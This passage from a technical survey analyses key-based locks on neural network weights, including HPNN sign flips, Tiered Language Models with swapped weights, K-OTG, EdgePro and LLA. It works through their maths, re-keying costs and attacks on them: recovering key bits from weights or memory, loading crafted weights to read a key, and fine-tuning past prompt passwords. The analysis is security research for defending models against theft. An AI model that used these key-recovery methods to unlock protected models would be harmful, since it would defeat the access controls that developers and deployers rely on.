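Take a neuron that ought to have weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5, and give it the key bit K = 1. The file then holds the negated values, (−2, 1) and −0.5. For the input (1, 1), the stored values give

(−2)(1) + (1)(1) − 0.5 = −1.5

The flipping unit turns −1.5 into 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The intended weights give the same result, since 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Without the key, the value stays at −1.5 and ReLU sets it to 0.

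HPNN produces this neuron's stored values by training with the key in place. The neuron looks like an ordinary one that somebody negated after training, but it isn't obvious that the two methods produce the same values.

### What training with the key adds

For a whole layer, collect the signs in a matrix D that has (−1)^K on its diagonal for each protected neuron, 1 for each unprotected neuron, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by D negates some rows, and doing it twice restores them, so DD is the identity matrix. The keyed layer computes

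D(Ax + b) = (DA)x + Db = A′x + b′

with A′ = DA and b′ = Db. An ordinary layer with weights A′ and bias b′ therefore gives exactly the same output.

Training preserves this match. Let G be the gradient that the ordinary layer would have for A′. By the chain rule, the keyed layer's gradient for A is DG, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

A_new = A − ηDG

Multiplying both sides by D gives

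DA_new = DA − ηG, which is A′_new = A′ − ηG

This is the ordinary update for A′. The same holds for the biases. The error signal passed to the previous layer also matches, because AᵀDδ = A′ᵀδ, where δ now lists the rates for all the layer's neurons. The argument therefore holds for every layer and, by repetition, for every step.

One training step on the neuron above confirms this. Suppose the correct output is 1, the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.2. The neuron outputs 1.5, which is 0.5 too high, so δ = 0.5.

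| | Ordinary neuron | Keyed neuron, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and bias before | (2, −1), 0.5 | (−2, 1), −0.5 |
| Output for (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | (0.5, 0.5), 0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5), −0.5 |
| Weights and bias after | (1.9, −1.1), 0.4 | (−1.9, 1.1), −0.4 |
| New output for (1, 1) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The only remaining difference is the starting point. A keyed run that starts from random weights A₀ matches an ordinary run that starts from DA₀. Standard methods draw the initial weights independently from a distribution symmetric about zero, and start the biases at zero or draw them the same way, so negating a row gives an equally likely starting point. Training with the key therefore yields the same models, with the same probabilities, as training normally and negating rows at the end.

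An HPNN model is therefore an ordinary model with some rows negated, at least for layers of this form. To lock a finished model, its holder can draw random key bits and negate the weights and bias of each neuron whose bit is 1. This takes no training data or training time. Negation loses no precision, because ordinary floating-point formats store the sign as a separate bit.

Training with the key is also no more secure than negating rows afterwards. Both methods produce each combination of file and key with the same probability, so any attack succeeds equally often against both.

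The same holds for Adam, a popular training method that scales each update using running averages of the gradient and of its square. If a row's gradients change sign, the first average changes sign and the second doesn't, so the update changes sign too. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) includes a proof that Adam's updates transform with the coordinates under sign flips, reorderings and combinations of the two, but not under any other orthogonal change of coordinates (a rotation or reflection).

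*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) confirms this numerically on a small matrix problem. Over 40 steps, Adam runs that differed only by sign flips and reordering matched to about 3 parts in 10¹⁶, which is rounding error. With general rotations, the parameters differed by up to 91%. So if the developer trains with Adam, the argument here doesn't extend to a lock that rotates a layer's values by an arbitrary angle.

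Learning theorists use a similar fact about sign flips of a network's inputs. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) lists Adam and the related method AdaGrad as unaffected by these flips when the first layer's initial weights are symmetric. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) gives a similar result that also covers plain gradient descent. Input flips act on the columns of the first weight matrix, whereas HPNN's flips act on rows in hidden layers.

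### Where the equivalence stops

The derivation needs weights that can absorb each sign, and not every part of a network has them.

Convolutional layers, common in image models, apply one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. If all positions share a key bit, negating the filter can cancel the bit's effect. If two positions have different bits, one needs a filter a and the other needs −a, so a single filter can't suit both unless it is zero. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes HPNN as protecting neurons at fixed locations, which could mean separate bits for separate positions. In that case, training fits the filter to the key, and a new key would require new training.

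Skip connections can cause a similar problem. They add a block's input x to its output F(x), so that information can bypass the block. In the original ResNet design, ReLU comes after this addition. A flip between the addition and ReLU gives

D(x + F(x)) = Dx + DF(x)

Negating rows in the block's last layer can cancel the sign flip on F(x), but no weights act on the bypassed x. Suppose that in one channel x is 3 and F(x) is 1, so the ordinary output is 4. After the lock negates the block's rows, F(x) becomes −1 and the sum is 2. The flip then makes the sum −2, and ReLU returns 0. To restore the 4, the block would have to produce −7, which is −2x − F(x), but negating its rows only changes the sign of F(x).

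Joint training could still find a network that works with flips in this position, but it would not be equivalent to an ordinary ResNet with negated rows, and it might be harder to train. When the block contributes little, a flipped channel passes −x to ReLU. Since x is usually the output of an earlier ReLU and therefore not negative, the result is zero, and the skip connection carries nothing through that channel. Moving the flip to the block's output, before the addition, avoids this and restores the equivalence.

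Many language models don't apply ReLU or a similar function directly to the skip path. If they also use RMSNorm, a normalisation step that only rescales values, negating the matching rows and columns of later layers' weights can compensate for sign flips on that path.

If a deployer fine-tunes an existing model by switching on the flipping units and starting training, the run matches an ordinary one that starts from a model with randomly negated rows, and that model may work very badly. The deployer can avoid this by negating those rows first and then fine-tuning with the key in place, which gives the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. But if the original model is public, a thief can compare its rows with the locked ones and see which point the opposite way, because fine-tuning usually changes weights too little to hide this.

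Some number formats also can't negate every value. An 8-bit two's-complement integer can be −128 but not +128, so a row that contains −128 can't be negated exactly. A deployer can avoid using −128, or lock the model before converting it to integers.

Finally, the derivation assumes that training uses the weights only with the key. Suppose the developer trains the same stored weights to do one thing with the key and another without it, adding the two losses:

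L₁(DA) + L₂(A) = L₁(A′) + L₂(DA′)

D now appears in the second term instead of the first. No choice of A′ removes it from both terms, so the key affects what the network learns.

### How closely the key and weights are entangled

Li and colleagues write in their HPNN study that training with a fixed key leaves the parameters and key bits "closely entangled". They consider schemes that scramble a network's inputs, outputs or convolutional filters easier to remove, because the key isn't tied to the learned parameters in this way.

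The stored weights don't work without the key, and there is no separate scrambling step that a thief could remove to get a working model. But the derivation shows that the key only determines one sign per protected neuron, and adding those signs after training binds the weights to the key in exactly the same way.

The same study explains geometrically why each sign hides little. A ReLU neuron switches on or off where Ax + b = 0, and negating the weights and bias doesn't move that boundary. Anyone with the file and the key bits of earlier layers can therefore locate it exactly. The neuron's own key bit determines only which side of the boundary it is active on, and Li and colleagues use this to recover keys.

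Training doesn't blend the key bits together either. Each bit changes only the sign of its own neuron's weights and bias. If ordinary training tends to produce negative biases in some layer, a positive stored bias there still suggests, even after joint training, that the neuron's key bit K is 1.

### Changing the key without retraining

Goldstein and colleagues call HPNN "not scalable" because a provider would have to retrain all of its models from scratch for every user with a different key. The objection applies to the published procedure, but where the equivalence holds, a provider with 1,000 customers can train once and produce 1,000 files by negating different rows in each.

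Re-keying works in the same way. To replace an old key with a new one, the holder computes

A_new = D_new D_old A_old

and does the same to the biases. This negates only the neurons whose bits differ between the two keys. Suppose a model has 4,096 protected neurons with 8,192 weights each, stored at two bytes per weight. A random new key changes about half the bits, so re-keying rewrites about 17 million weights, or 34 megabytes. The holder doesn't need the training data or the original unlocked file.

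Devices can also have different keys without needing different files. In Qiu and colleagues' own scheme, each device derives a secret from its physical characteristics, and the provider gives the user a second value. The device combines the two by exclusive-or to get the model's key. Qiu and colleagues list it as an advantage over HPNN that they don't need to know the device's key during training, but HPNN could use the same method. If device d has the secret P_d and the model's key is K, the provider issues

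U_d = K ⊕ P_d

Every device then recovers the same K, while a U_d copied to another device gives the wrong key. But if K leaks once, everyone can unlock the shared file.

As with encryption, re-keying doesn't help once a thief has both the old key and the old file. Anyone who has both the old and new files can also see which rows changed sign, which reveals every bit that differs between the keys. If they also have the old key, they can work out the new one. A deployer that re-keys after a leak therefore has to delete old copies, including backups.

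### When the deployer holds the key

With joint training, a deployer that buys a model from a developer would have to choose its key before training and share it with the developer. If the deployer negates the rows itself, it can choose the key after delivery and keep it secret. The developer still has its own unlocked copy, so this method protects only the copies that the deployer makes.

A TPM may not be able to store such a key directly, because the 4,096 bits in the example take up 512 bytes and the sealed objects described earlier hold at most 128 bytes. The deployer can instead seal a 32-byte seed and have the loading software derive the key bits from it with a cryptographic function.

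On standard servers, the lock adds little to encryption. A GPU without flipping units needs either the unlocked rows or the key in ordinary memory, so an attacker with root access to the running host can defeat the lock, just as they can defeat encryption. Encryption hides every weight in the stored file, while sign flips hide only one bit per protected neuron. Decryption is fast enough on a server that there is little reason to choose the weaker protection to save time.

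HPNN offers extra protection only if the accelerator has flipping units and keeps the key inaccessible to the host. An intruder who copies the weights from memory then gets the locked version. The accelerator must also keep its intermediate results private, because anyone who can see which protected neurons are active for a known input can work out their key bits.

Such an accelerator doesn't ensure that only approved weights run, which is the deployer's other aim. If the flipping units are always on, a model prepared without the key will malfunction, but anyone allowed to load their own weights can work out the key. They set a layer's weights to 0 and its biases to 1, and each protected neuron outputs 1 if its bit is 0, and 0 if its bit is 1. They can then take any model they want to run and negate the rows for neurons whose bit is 1. Li and colleagues rule out this attack on LLA, their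 own later design, by assuming that the attacker can't run an unauthorised model on the hardware. A deployer would have to enforce that with a signature check before loading, and the check would keep other models off the machine even without the lock.

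## Training one set of weights to work both with and without a key

HPNN's equivalence to an ordinary model no longer holds if the same weights must also be useful without the key. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) trains language models that meet this requirement, called Tiered Language Models. Anyone can run the released file as an ordinary public model. A user with the key can rearrange about 5% of the weights to get a second model with extra, private capabilities.

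The developer creates the key and gives it to approved users. Attackers have the whole file from the start because the developer has published it.

### What the key rearranges

Each layer of a standard language model has two main parts: an attention part, with several heads that combine information from earlier words, and a feedforward part, with thousands of neurons that each have a row of input weights and a column of output weights. The key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges a whole head or neuron with another of the same kind in a different layer. The swaps change the positions of the weights but not their values. According to McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, the page for one of the released models, applying the same swaps again restores the public weights.

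The swaps have to be between different layers. Swapping two whole neurons within a layer only changes the order in which the layer adds up their outputs, so the result stays the same.

If there are N positions and the key contains k swaps, the number of possible keys is

M = N! / ((N − 2k)! · 2^k · k!)

For example, four positions and one swap give six possible keys. Storing one of M possible keys takes at least log₂ M bits. El Feghali and colleagues calculate this as 5.85 kilobytes for a model with 180 million weights and 539 kilobytes for one with 200 billion. They compare this with LoRA, a common way to add a capability by training small extra matrices while the original weights stay fixed. A LoRA adapter that performs about as well in Spanish as the keyed 180-million-weight model takes 3 megabytes.

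### Why training has to include the key

Suppose a tiny model computes

y = (a + c)x + (b + d)

and the key swaps a and b. With the key, the model computes (b + c)x + (a + d). Ordinary training on the task y = 2x + 5 might end at a = 2, b = 5 and c = d = 0, which gives 5x + 2 with the key. Training both versions together can instead find a = b = 0, c = 2 and d = 5, which gives 2x + 5 either way.

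El Feghali and colleagues do the same with a language model in a first stage, joint pretraining. Call the movable weights S and the others R. Each training step runs public text through the model in both arrangements, which gives two losses, L_pub and L_key. The gradients used for the update are

for S: ∂L_key/∂S

for R: ½ ∂L_pub/∂R + ½ ∂L_key/∂R

Training can therefore reduce the public model's errors only by adjusting the 95% of weights that don't move, so the public model comes to depend less on the movable 5%.

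The second stage adds the private capability. Training freezes R and updates only S, using private data with the key applied. It minimises

L_private + β · KL(P_before ‖ P_after)

P_before and P_after are the public model's predictions on public text before and after this stage. The KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed, and β (0.1 in the experiments) sets the weight of this penalty.

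The tiny model shows why the penalty is needed. If only a and b can change, computing 3x + 4 with the key requires a = −1 and b = 1, and the public version then computes x + 6. A real language model has far more weights, so it can more easily hold a private capability that barely affects the public predictions.

The penalty requires keeping a frozen copy of the pretrained model in memory. El Feghali and colleagues also tried dropping the penalty and continuing to train both arrangements on public text. This saved memory and improved the keyed model's Spanish, but it preserved the public model slightly less well and was less reliable with several keys.

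### Permuting a finished model

El Feghali and colleagues tested whether they could skip joint pretraining by randomly swapping weights in a finished model, Qwen-3-8B. Moving 5% of the weights lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 74.7% to 50.8%, and moving more lowered it further. They say that this destroys the model's capabilities, which seems too strong for the 5% case, since the model still answers about half the questions correctly. But the loss is far too large for a private tier that is supposed to be better than the public one.

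Applying a key to an ordinary model with 180 million weights gave it a loss above 5.0 on English text before fine-tuning, compared with about 3.1 for a jointly trained model of the same size. A loss of 5.0 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 148 equally likely word fragments, while 3.1 corresponds to about 22. Fine-tuning the keyed arrangement on 2 billion fragments of Spanish recovered only part of the difference.

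These tests show that a permutation can't add a second working model to a finished one. Permutation might still work as a lock for a finished model, because a thief would get the damaged version and the key would repair it. However, a wrong-key accuracy of 50.8% is rather high for a lock.

### What the second model costs and gains

The two main models have 180 million and 650 million weights and were trained on 18 billion and 65 billion tokens, respectively. Running both arrangements at every training step roughly doubles the computation. In tests on the smaller model, running the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps cut the extra computation to about 5%, and the keyed model was almost as good.

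Public performance is also slightly worse. The smaller model took about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same public loss. If both figures hold together, matching an ordinary model's public quality takes about 11% more computation. But the main experiments ran the keyed arrangement at every step, so they used about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

The private capabilities were a new language (Spanish), instruction following and a set of invented facts. In the larger model, the keyed version's Spanish improved steadily while its English stayed stable, and the public version's Spanish did not improve. In the smaller model, the keyed version memorised all the facts in 400 invented biographies, and the public version recalled none of them.

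For instruction following, El Feghali and colleagues used another language model as a judge. The keyed version's win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85%, while the public version's fell to about 15%. The final figures add up to roughly 100%, so the judge was probably comparing the two versions with each other. If so, the win rates show a clear difference between the versions but don't measure how good the keyed model is. The keyed model's answers were still poor at this size. When asked to complete "The capital of Spain is" in Spanish, it answered that the capital is one of the cities in the province of Madrid.

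They also trained a version with three keys, each of which moves a different 5% of the weights. The private capabilities were German, Turkish and Spanish. The tiers are cumulative, so a user of the third tier applies all three keys and gets all three languages. Adding the languages one after another changed the public model's loss by less than 0.005.

### Attacks on the private tier

To simulate an attacker who has half of the biographies, El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned the public model on that half without the key. The model learned that half perfectly but recalled none of the hidden facts in the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. However, it learned the first half about as fast as models that had never seen any biographies, so the lock doesn't stop a thief from teaching the public model something new, such as Spanish, if they have the text to train it on. The lock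 is more useful for protecting private information that the thief can't get elsewhere.

Knowing part of the key didn't help much either. El Feghali and colleagues applied random subsets of the correct swaps, and recall stayed near zero until the subset included more than 90% of them. This is encouraging, but the model's loss may improve gradually even while recall of exact facts stays near zero, and an attacker could use that loss to guide a search for the key. The attacker wouldn't need private data to measure it, because joint pretraining makes the fully keyed model good at ordinary English too. El Feghali and colleagues did not test a search guided by loss, and they acknowledge that they have no proof of security.

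The weights also reveal part of the key. Neurons that the key moves tend to have smaller weights after private fine-tuning. An attacker who knows how many heads and neurons move, and picks those with the smallest weights, gets about 54% of them right, compared with around 5% for random picks. The attacker would still have to work out which ones to pair.

### Holding the key in a TPM or HSM

A key for the 650-million-weight model takes at least 12.7 kilobytes, which is too large for a TPM to seal directly. The deployer can protect the list of swaps with envelope encryption, using either a TPM or an HSM. The deployer can also seal a short seed, as with HPNN, but only if the developer generated the swaps from that seed before pretraining.

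El Feghali and colleagues did not test a TPM or an HSM. McGill-NLP publishes the key to its 70-million-weight model as a plain file next to the weights, which is reasonable for a research demonstration. In the existing software, applying a key rewrites the affected weights in GPU memory, which takes under 4 milliseconds for models with up to a billion weights and about 41 milliseconds for one with 30 billion. An attacker who can read that memory gets a usable copy of the private model and can compare it with the public file to recover every swap. El Feghali and colleagues suggest leaving the weights in place and using a map of positions instead, but then the map would be in memory.

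As with HPNN, the developer knows the deployer's key. This kind of training can keep the private tier from a thief who has the file but not the key, but it can't make the stolen copy useless, because the file still works as the public model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model so that restricted knowledge sits in separate groups of neurons, or modules, which a deployer can delete. One training run gives a model that can be used with many combinations of modules, and the method was tested on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. In a model with 800 million weights, deleting the restricted modules worked almost as well as never training on the restricted data. After an attacker fine-tuned the remaining model, it did about as well on that data as an ordinary model 63% of the way through training, compared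 with 58% for models that had never seen the data. A deployer could encrypt the modules and store them separately from the main file, so a thief who took only that file would not have the restricted weights.

### Cheaper training with a key

Pretraining a language model for each key is expensive, so other researchers have tried fine-tuning an existing model or training a small one. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) trains a LoRA adapter on two versions of each example. The target is the normal answer when the prompt begins with the right key, and a marker that means the request is blocked when the key is missing. General, coding and maths requests each have their own key.

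A small piece of added software, called a hook, also changes the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers the output layer uses to predict the next word fragment. The hook reorders these numbers, flips some signs and applies three reflections. Together these form an orthonormal transform, which preserves lengths and angles and can be undone exactly. For each request, the software derives a new transform from a server secret and a random value. An authorised request is supposed to get the inverse transform.

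The published formula applies that inverse to a state that hasn't been scrambled yet, so the inverse would itself scramble the state. However, the proof multiplies the transform by its inverse, and the model gave identical authorised answers under five different random values, so the software presumably applies both transforms or neither. If so, the lock depends on the hook and the adapter's training, because the transform doesn't alter the stored weights. Khan acknowledges that a thief can delete the hook. The thief then has to defeat only the adapter's learned response to a password in the prompt. El Feghali and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few examples were enough to defeat such passwords.

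Khan tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion, using about 20 examples per task. Requests with the right key for their role succeeded at least 91% of the time, and those with another role's key at most 10%. The hook made both models about 40% slower. On a small set of maths problems, accuracy for authorised requests fell from 94% to 67% for Llama and rose from 35% to 40% for Qwen, but the sample is too small to show much about how the lock affects accuracy. The server secret is short enough to fit easily in a TPM or HSM, though Khan tested neither.

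Training image classifiers on images altered block by block with a key, the approach mentioned earlier, also loses less accuracy. MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, shuffle the pixel values in each square block, or invert or encrypt some of them, in the same way for every block. Users need the key to prepare their inputs. The results depend heavily on the method and block size. Their unprotected networks reach 95.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.70% on ImageNet, two standard image collections.

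| Dataset and alteration | Block width | Right key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, inversion | 4 pixels | 93.41% | 12.67% |
| CIFAR-10, inversion | 16 pixels | 92.68% | 88.27% |
| ImageNet, shuffling | 2 pixels | 73.00% | 46.57% |
| ImageNet, shuffling and inversion | 4 pixels | 72.15% | 0.21% |

Inversion with the widest blocks barely protects the CIFAR-10 model. Even with 4-pixel blocks, an attacker with 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set, could retrain the inversion-locked model to 87.06% accuracy with a wrong key. MaungMaung and Kiya consider the method robust because this is below the original model's accuracy, but that accuracy would be enough for many thieves. With 1,000 images, the attacker reached only 47.41%.

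*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021) describes a variant that shuffles values inside the network instead of in the image, but still trains with the key. *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer* (Kiya, Iijima and colleagues, 2022) removes the need to train with the key for vision transformers, which begin by multiplying each block of pixels by a matrix. Reordering the matrix's rows and changing their signs makes a trained model work with shuffled and inverted images, so a new key requires no further training. In the paper's scenario, the client holds the key, and an untrusted cloud provider runs the altered model without seeing the original images.

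In *EdgePro*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) train one network to predict correctly with the key and incorrectly without it. They pick about 5% of the neurons in each layer and give each of these neurons a secret output value between 0 and 1. Each layer also gets a secret scale factor. The neurons' positions, their values and the scale factors make up the password that serves as the key. Training alternates between batches that fix the chosen neurons at their secret values and use correct labels, and batches that leave those neurons free and use wrong labels.

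Across twelve combinations of network and dataset, accuracy with the password was on average 1.63 percentage points lower than after normal training, and accuracy without it was about the same as random guessing. Running the locked network took 36.5% longer. On CIFAR-10, increasing the share of locked neurons from 10% to 50% made each pass through the training data take several times as long and reduced accuracy by 13.8%.

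Chen and colleagues also tried to find the password by searching. With one locked neuron in a small digit classifier, the search found a substitute password that restored accuracy to 97.90%. With three locked neurons, some searches reached the 48-hour time limit. But they searched through individual neurons and values, and an attacker with labelled images could probably adjust the values by gradient descent instead.

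EdgePro's main weakness is that the password has to be in memory while the model runs, and Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the device's memory at any time. An attacker who has the password can also write out an ordinary unlocked network, because the fixed outputs are constants that the next layer's biases can absorb. Chen and colleagues leave protecting the password to future work and suggest encrypting it, but even with the encryption key in a TPM, the decrypted password would still be in memory while the model runs.

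### Separate keys for ten deployers

Suppose ten deployers each want their own key to the 650-million-weight tiered model and replace it once a year. El Feghali and colleagues pretrained that model for about 3.5 days on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours. Adding Spanish took about 10 hours on the same machines, another 80 GPU-hours. Under their procedure, both stages repeat for every key, because the keyed arrangement takes part in pretraining. With N deployers, the initial keys cost

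N × (672 + 80) = 752N GPU-hours

and each annual rotation costs the same again. For ten deployers, that is 7,520 GPU-hours at the start and 7,520 every year. Running the keyed arrangement once every 20 steps would cut pretraining to about 353 GPU-hours if time falls in line with computation, or 4,330 for all ten deployers including fine-tuning.

One run can also prepare several keys. Pretraining the 180-million-weight model with three keys took about 128 GPU-hours, compared with 96 for one. But these tiers are cumulative. Twenty separate keys that each move 5% of the weights would leave no weights fixed for the public model.

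The developer could change the key with much less computation by shuffling whole neurons and heads within each layer of a finished file, although El Feghali and colleagues did not test this. The order of neurons and heads within a layer doesn't matter, so the public model stays the same. The shuffle moves the neurons that the key swaps, so the file needs a new list of swaps. For example, "swap neuron 12 in layer 3 with neuron 80 in layer 7" might become "swap neuron 451 in layer 3 with neuron 6 in layer 7." The new list produces the same private model as before, while the old list moves the wrong neurons.

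The developer could therefore pretrain once, fine-tune separately for each deployer if the deployers' private data differ, and give each deployer a shuffled file with its own key.

| Method for ten deployers | Initial GPU-hours | GPU-hours per rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training for each key | 7,520 | 7,520 |
| Separate training, keyed arrangement once every 20 steps | about 4,330 | about 4,330 |
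| One pretraining run, separate fine-tuning, shuffled files | 1,472 | almost none |
| One shared key, encrypted separately for each deployer | 752 | 752 |

Anyone with two of these shuffled files can match most neurons by their values, so a deployer that gets another's file can use its own file and key to work out the other key. As with HPNN, a new key doesn't help against anyone who has the old key and the old file, so shuffling can't revoke a leaked key for an openly released model. The shared key in the last row is simple to distribute, since an HSM or each deployer's TPM can protect its own encrypted copy, but one leak exposes the private tier for everyone.

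The papers on methods that need less compute don't report training time in GPU-hours. Changing the key for MaungMaung and Kiya's classifiers takes another 200 passes through the training data for CIFAR, or 15 for ImageNet when starting from pretrained weights. *An Access Control Method with Secret Key for Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022) lists this retraining as a drawback of earlier key-based methods. EdgePro's published procedure also repeats its alternating training for a new password. With K-OTG, the operator can replace the server secret without retraining. However, the role keys appear in the training examples, so changing them requires retraining the adapter unless the server checks the keys itself.

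## Adding a key to a trained model by rearranging its weights

Two networks with different weights can compute the same function. Reordering a layer's neurons, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves every output of the network unchanged. So does doubling one neuron's output and halving the weights the next layer applies to it. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many such changes, in which one layer compensates for a change in another.

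The changes that cancel depend on what lies between the two layers. If there is nothing between them, the first layer can apply any invertible matrix and the second its inverse. With ReLU in between, reordering the neurons still works, as does multiplying a neuron by a positive number, because ReLU(2z) is twice ReLU(z). With tanh, another common nonlinear function, reordering and sign flips work but scaling doesn't. In the original attention design, the query and key weights can absorb an invertible matrix and its inverse, and so can the value and output weights.

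A post-hoc lock stores one half of such a pair in the weights, and the key supplies the other half. Negating the rows of a trained HPNN-style network is one example. Tiered Language Models differ because their training prepares the network for the rearrangement.

### An example with two neurons

In this example, a layer of two ReLU neurons has weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and no biases. For the input (2, 1), the neurons output 3 and 1. The next layer has one neuron with weights (2, −1), so it outputs 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The table shows three ways to lock this network.

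| Lock | Values reaching the next layer | Weights stored there | Result without the key | What the key does | Result with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) | −1 | Swaps the two values | 5 |
| Scaling | (0.75, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.5 | Multiplies the first value by 4 | 5 |
| Rotation, then swap | (2.83, 1.41) | (2.12, 0.71) | 7 | Swaps the two values | 5 |

In the scaling lock, the file stores the first neuron's weights divided by four. In the last row, a rotation replaces the two values with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Applying the same rotation to the next layer's weights leaves the result unchanged. Those weights are then swapped. Only the swap is secret, so the rotation can be public.

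A rotation has to come after ReLU, because swapping the two steps changes the result. If the neurons' sums were 3 and −1, ReLU followed by the rotation would give (2.12, 2.12), while the rotation followed by ReLU would give (1.41, 2.83). Reordering the neurons gives the same result before or after ReLU, so a lock can merge the reordering into the first layer's weights.

### Swapping parts of an image classifier

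Goldstein and colleagues criticised HPNN for needing retraining, and in 2021 they proposed a lock for image classifiers that are already trained. The developer lists pairs of filters, or pairs of rows or columns within filters, and each key bit determines whether one pair is swapped. The list can be public. An authorised accelerator keeps the key in a register and restores the weights' original order as it loads them, so each customer can have a different key without retraining.

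With a 32-bit key, swapping whole filters lowered accuracy by 17% to 62% across three networks, while swapping rows or columns lowered it by at most 2% even with 64 bits. Filter swaps, like HPNN, could also reveal the lock by distorting how often the network predicted each category. Goldstein and colleagues therefore tried 20 filter swaps together with 108 row swaps. A genetic search, which derives new guesses at the key from the best earlier ones, then brought one network, AlexNet, back to within about 4% of its original accuracy. Most of the row swaps evidently had little effect on accuracy, so the search didn't need to get them right.

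### How LLA chooses what to shuffle

Large language models are even harder to damage with random swaps. Li and colleagues cite findings that a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights loses little performance when a quarter of its layers are removed, and that more than 95% of the feedforward neurons in OPT-175B are inactive during use. LLA, their lock for trained language models, therefore targets outliers, values far larger than the rest that tend to appear in the same positions throughout a model. In a Llama model with 7 billion weights, suppressing the top six outliers did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights.

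LLA works on a single feedforward part, which normally computes

Y = σ(X W_up) W_down

Here each row of X describes one word fragment, W_up produces the neurons' inputs, and W_down combines their outputs. The procedure has six steps.

1. The developer finds the first block (an attention part and its feedforward part) whose output contains outliers. Outliers usually persist from block to block, so locking a later one would let a thief learn their positions from earlier blocks.
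2. The developer runs random inputs through the model and measures the average size of each feature in the feedforward part's output. Features more than five times the mean count as outliers.
3. Each neuron gets a score, its average output times the total size of its weights to the outlier features. A neuron with an average output of 2 and weights of 3 and −1 to two outlier features scores 2 × (3 + 1) = 8.
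4. A matrix P moves the highest-scoring neurons to the front.
5. A matrix R rotates those neurons' outputs, which mixes them together.
6. A matrix K, the key, shuffles the rotated values within small groups, normally of 16.

The locked computation is

Y = σ(X W_up P) R K (Kᵀ Rᵀ Pᵀ W_down)

All three matrices are orthogonal, so each gives the identity matrix when multiplied by its transpose (marked ᵀ). K and Kᵀ are adjacent and cancel, which puts R and Rᵀ next to each other, so they cancel too. P only reorders entries, so it can move outside σ and cancel with Pᵀ. This leaves the original formula.

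The file stores W_up P as one matrix and everything in the last bracket as another. It also has to include R, because the rotation comes after σ and the accelerator must compute it each time. Only K is missing. With a wrong key K′, the formula becomes

Y′ = σ(X W_up P) R K′Kᵀ Rᵀ Pᵀ W_down

The shuffle K′Kᵀ stays between R and Rᵀ and prevents them from cancelling. Many newer models have a gated feedforward part, with a second matrix alongside W_up. For these, the developer applies P to both matrices and puts R after the step that multiplies their outputs together.

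### What the rotation adds

Without R, a thief could silence the protected neurons one at a time to find the few that matter, then try every order of them. The rest could stay in the wrong places without doing much harm.

R uses a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to one another. Dividing it by √n, where n is the number of protected neurons, makes it orthogonal. Li and colleagues also flip some signs at random. With four neurons and outputs of (8, 0, 0, 0), the rotation gives four values of 4 or −4. The thief then has to place four values of equal magnitude correctly instead of one dominant value. The squares sum to 64 before and after the rotation, and the transposed rotation in the stored weights recovers the original outputs, apart from rounding error.

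Li and colleagues tested their design by removing parts of it and trying 100 random keys on one model. Without the rotation, some wrong keys left the model working fairly well because they happened to keep most of the important neurons in place. When the lock was applied to a different block or different neurons, wrong keys did almost no damage to the model's performance.

### Why 16 neurons need 56 key bits

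The accelerator shuffles each group with a Beneš network, a grid of switches that each have two inputs and two outputs. A key bit tells its switch either to pass the two values straight through or to swap them. Munro, Raman and colleagues (2011), in *Succinct Representations of Permutations and Functions*, give the number of switches for n inputs, where n is a power of two:

n log₂ n − n/2

A group of 16 inputs needs 16 × 4 − 8 = 56 switches, arranged in seven columns of eight, which gives 3.5 key bits per neuron. A group of four needs 4 × 2 − 2 = 6 switches, or 1.5 key bits per neuron. In both cases, the switches can be set to produce any order of the inputs.

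The key has more bits than the secret it represents. Each group of 16 values uses 56 key bits, which have about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ settings, but the values have only 16! possible orders, about 2.1 × 10¹³. On average, 3,444 settings therefore give the same order, and each group's secret is only log₂(16!), or 44.25, bits. A lock with 2,048 neurons has 128 groups, so its 7,168-bit key represents only about 5,664 bits of secret.

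Random switch settings don't make every order equally likely, either. *Multiparty Protocol that Usually Shuffles* (2021) describes the mapping from settings to orders as many-to-one. A group of four has 64 settings and 24 orders, and 64 isn't divisible by 24, so some orders must come up more often than others. A developer can avoid this by choosing a random order first and then working out switch settings that produce it.

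This loss matters little in practice, because even 44 bits per group across 128 groups leaves far too many combinations to try. An attacker could more realistically work out the order gradually, using the model's outputs as a guide.

### Tests on four language models

Li and colleagues locked four models from the Minitron family and tested them with between 256 and 8,192 protected neurons. They measured the models' ability with MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The last column is calculated from the published layer sizes.

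| Model | MMLU score before locking | Weights in the locked feedforward part |
|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B | 54.6% | 57 million |
| Llama-3.1 Minitron 4B | 58.2% | 85 million |
| Minitron 8B | 60.9% | 134 million |
| Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | 65.2% | 142 million |

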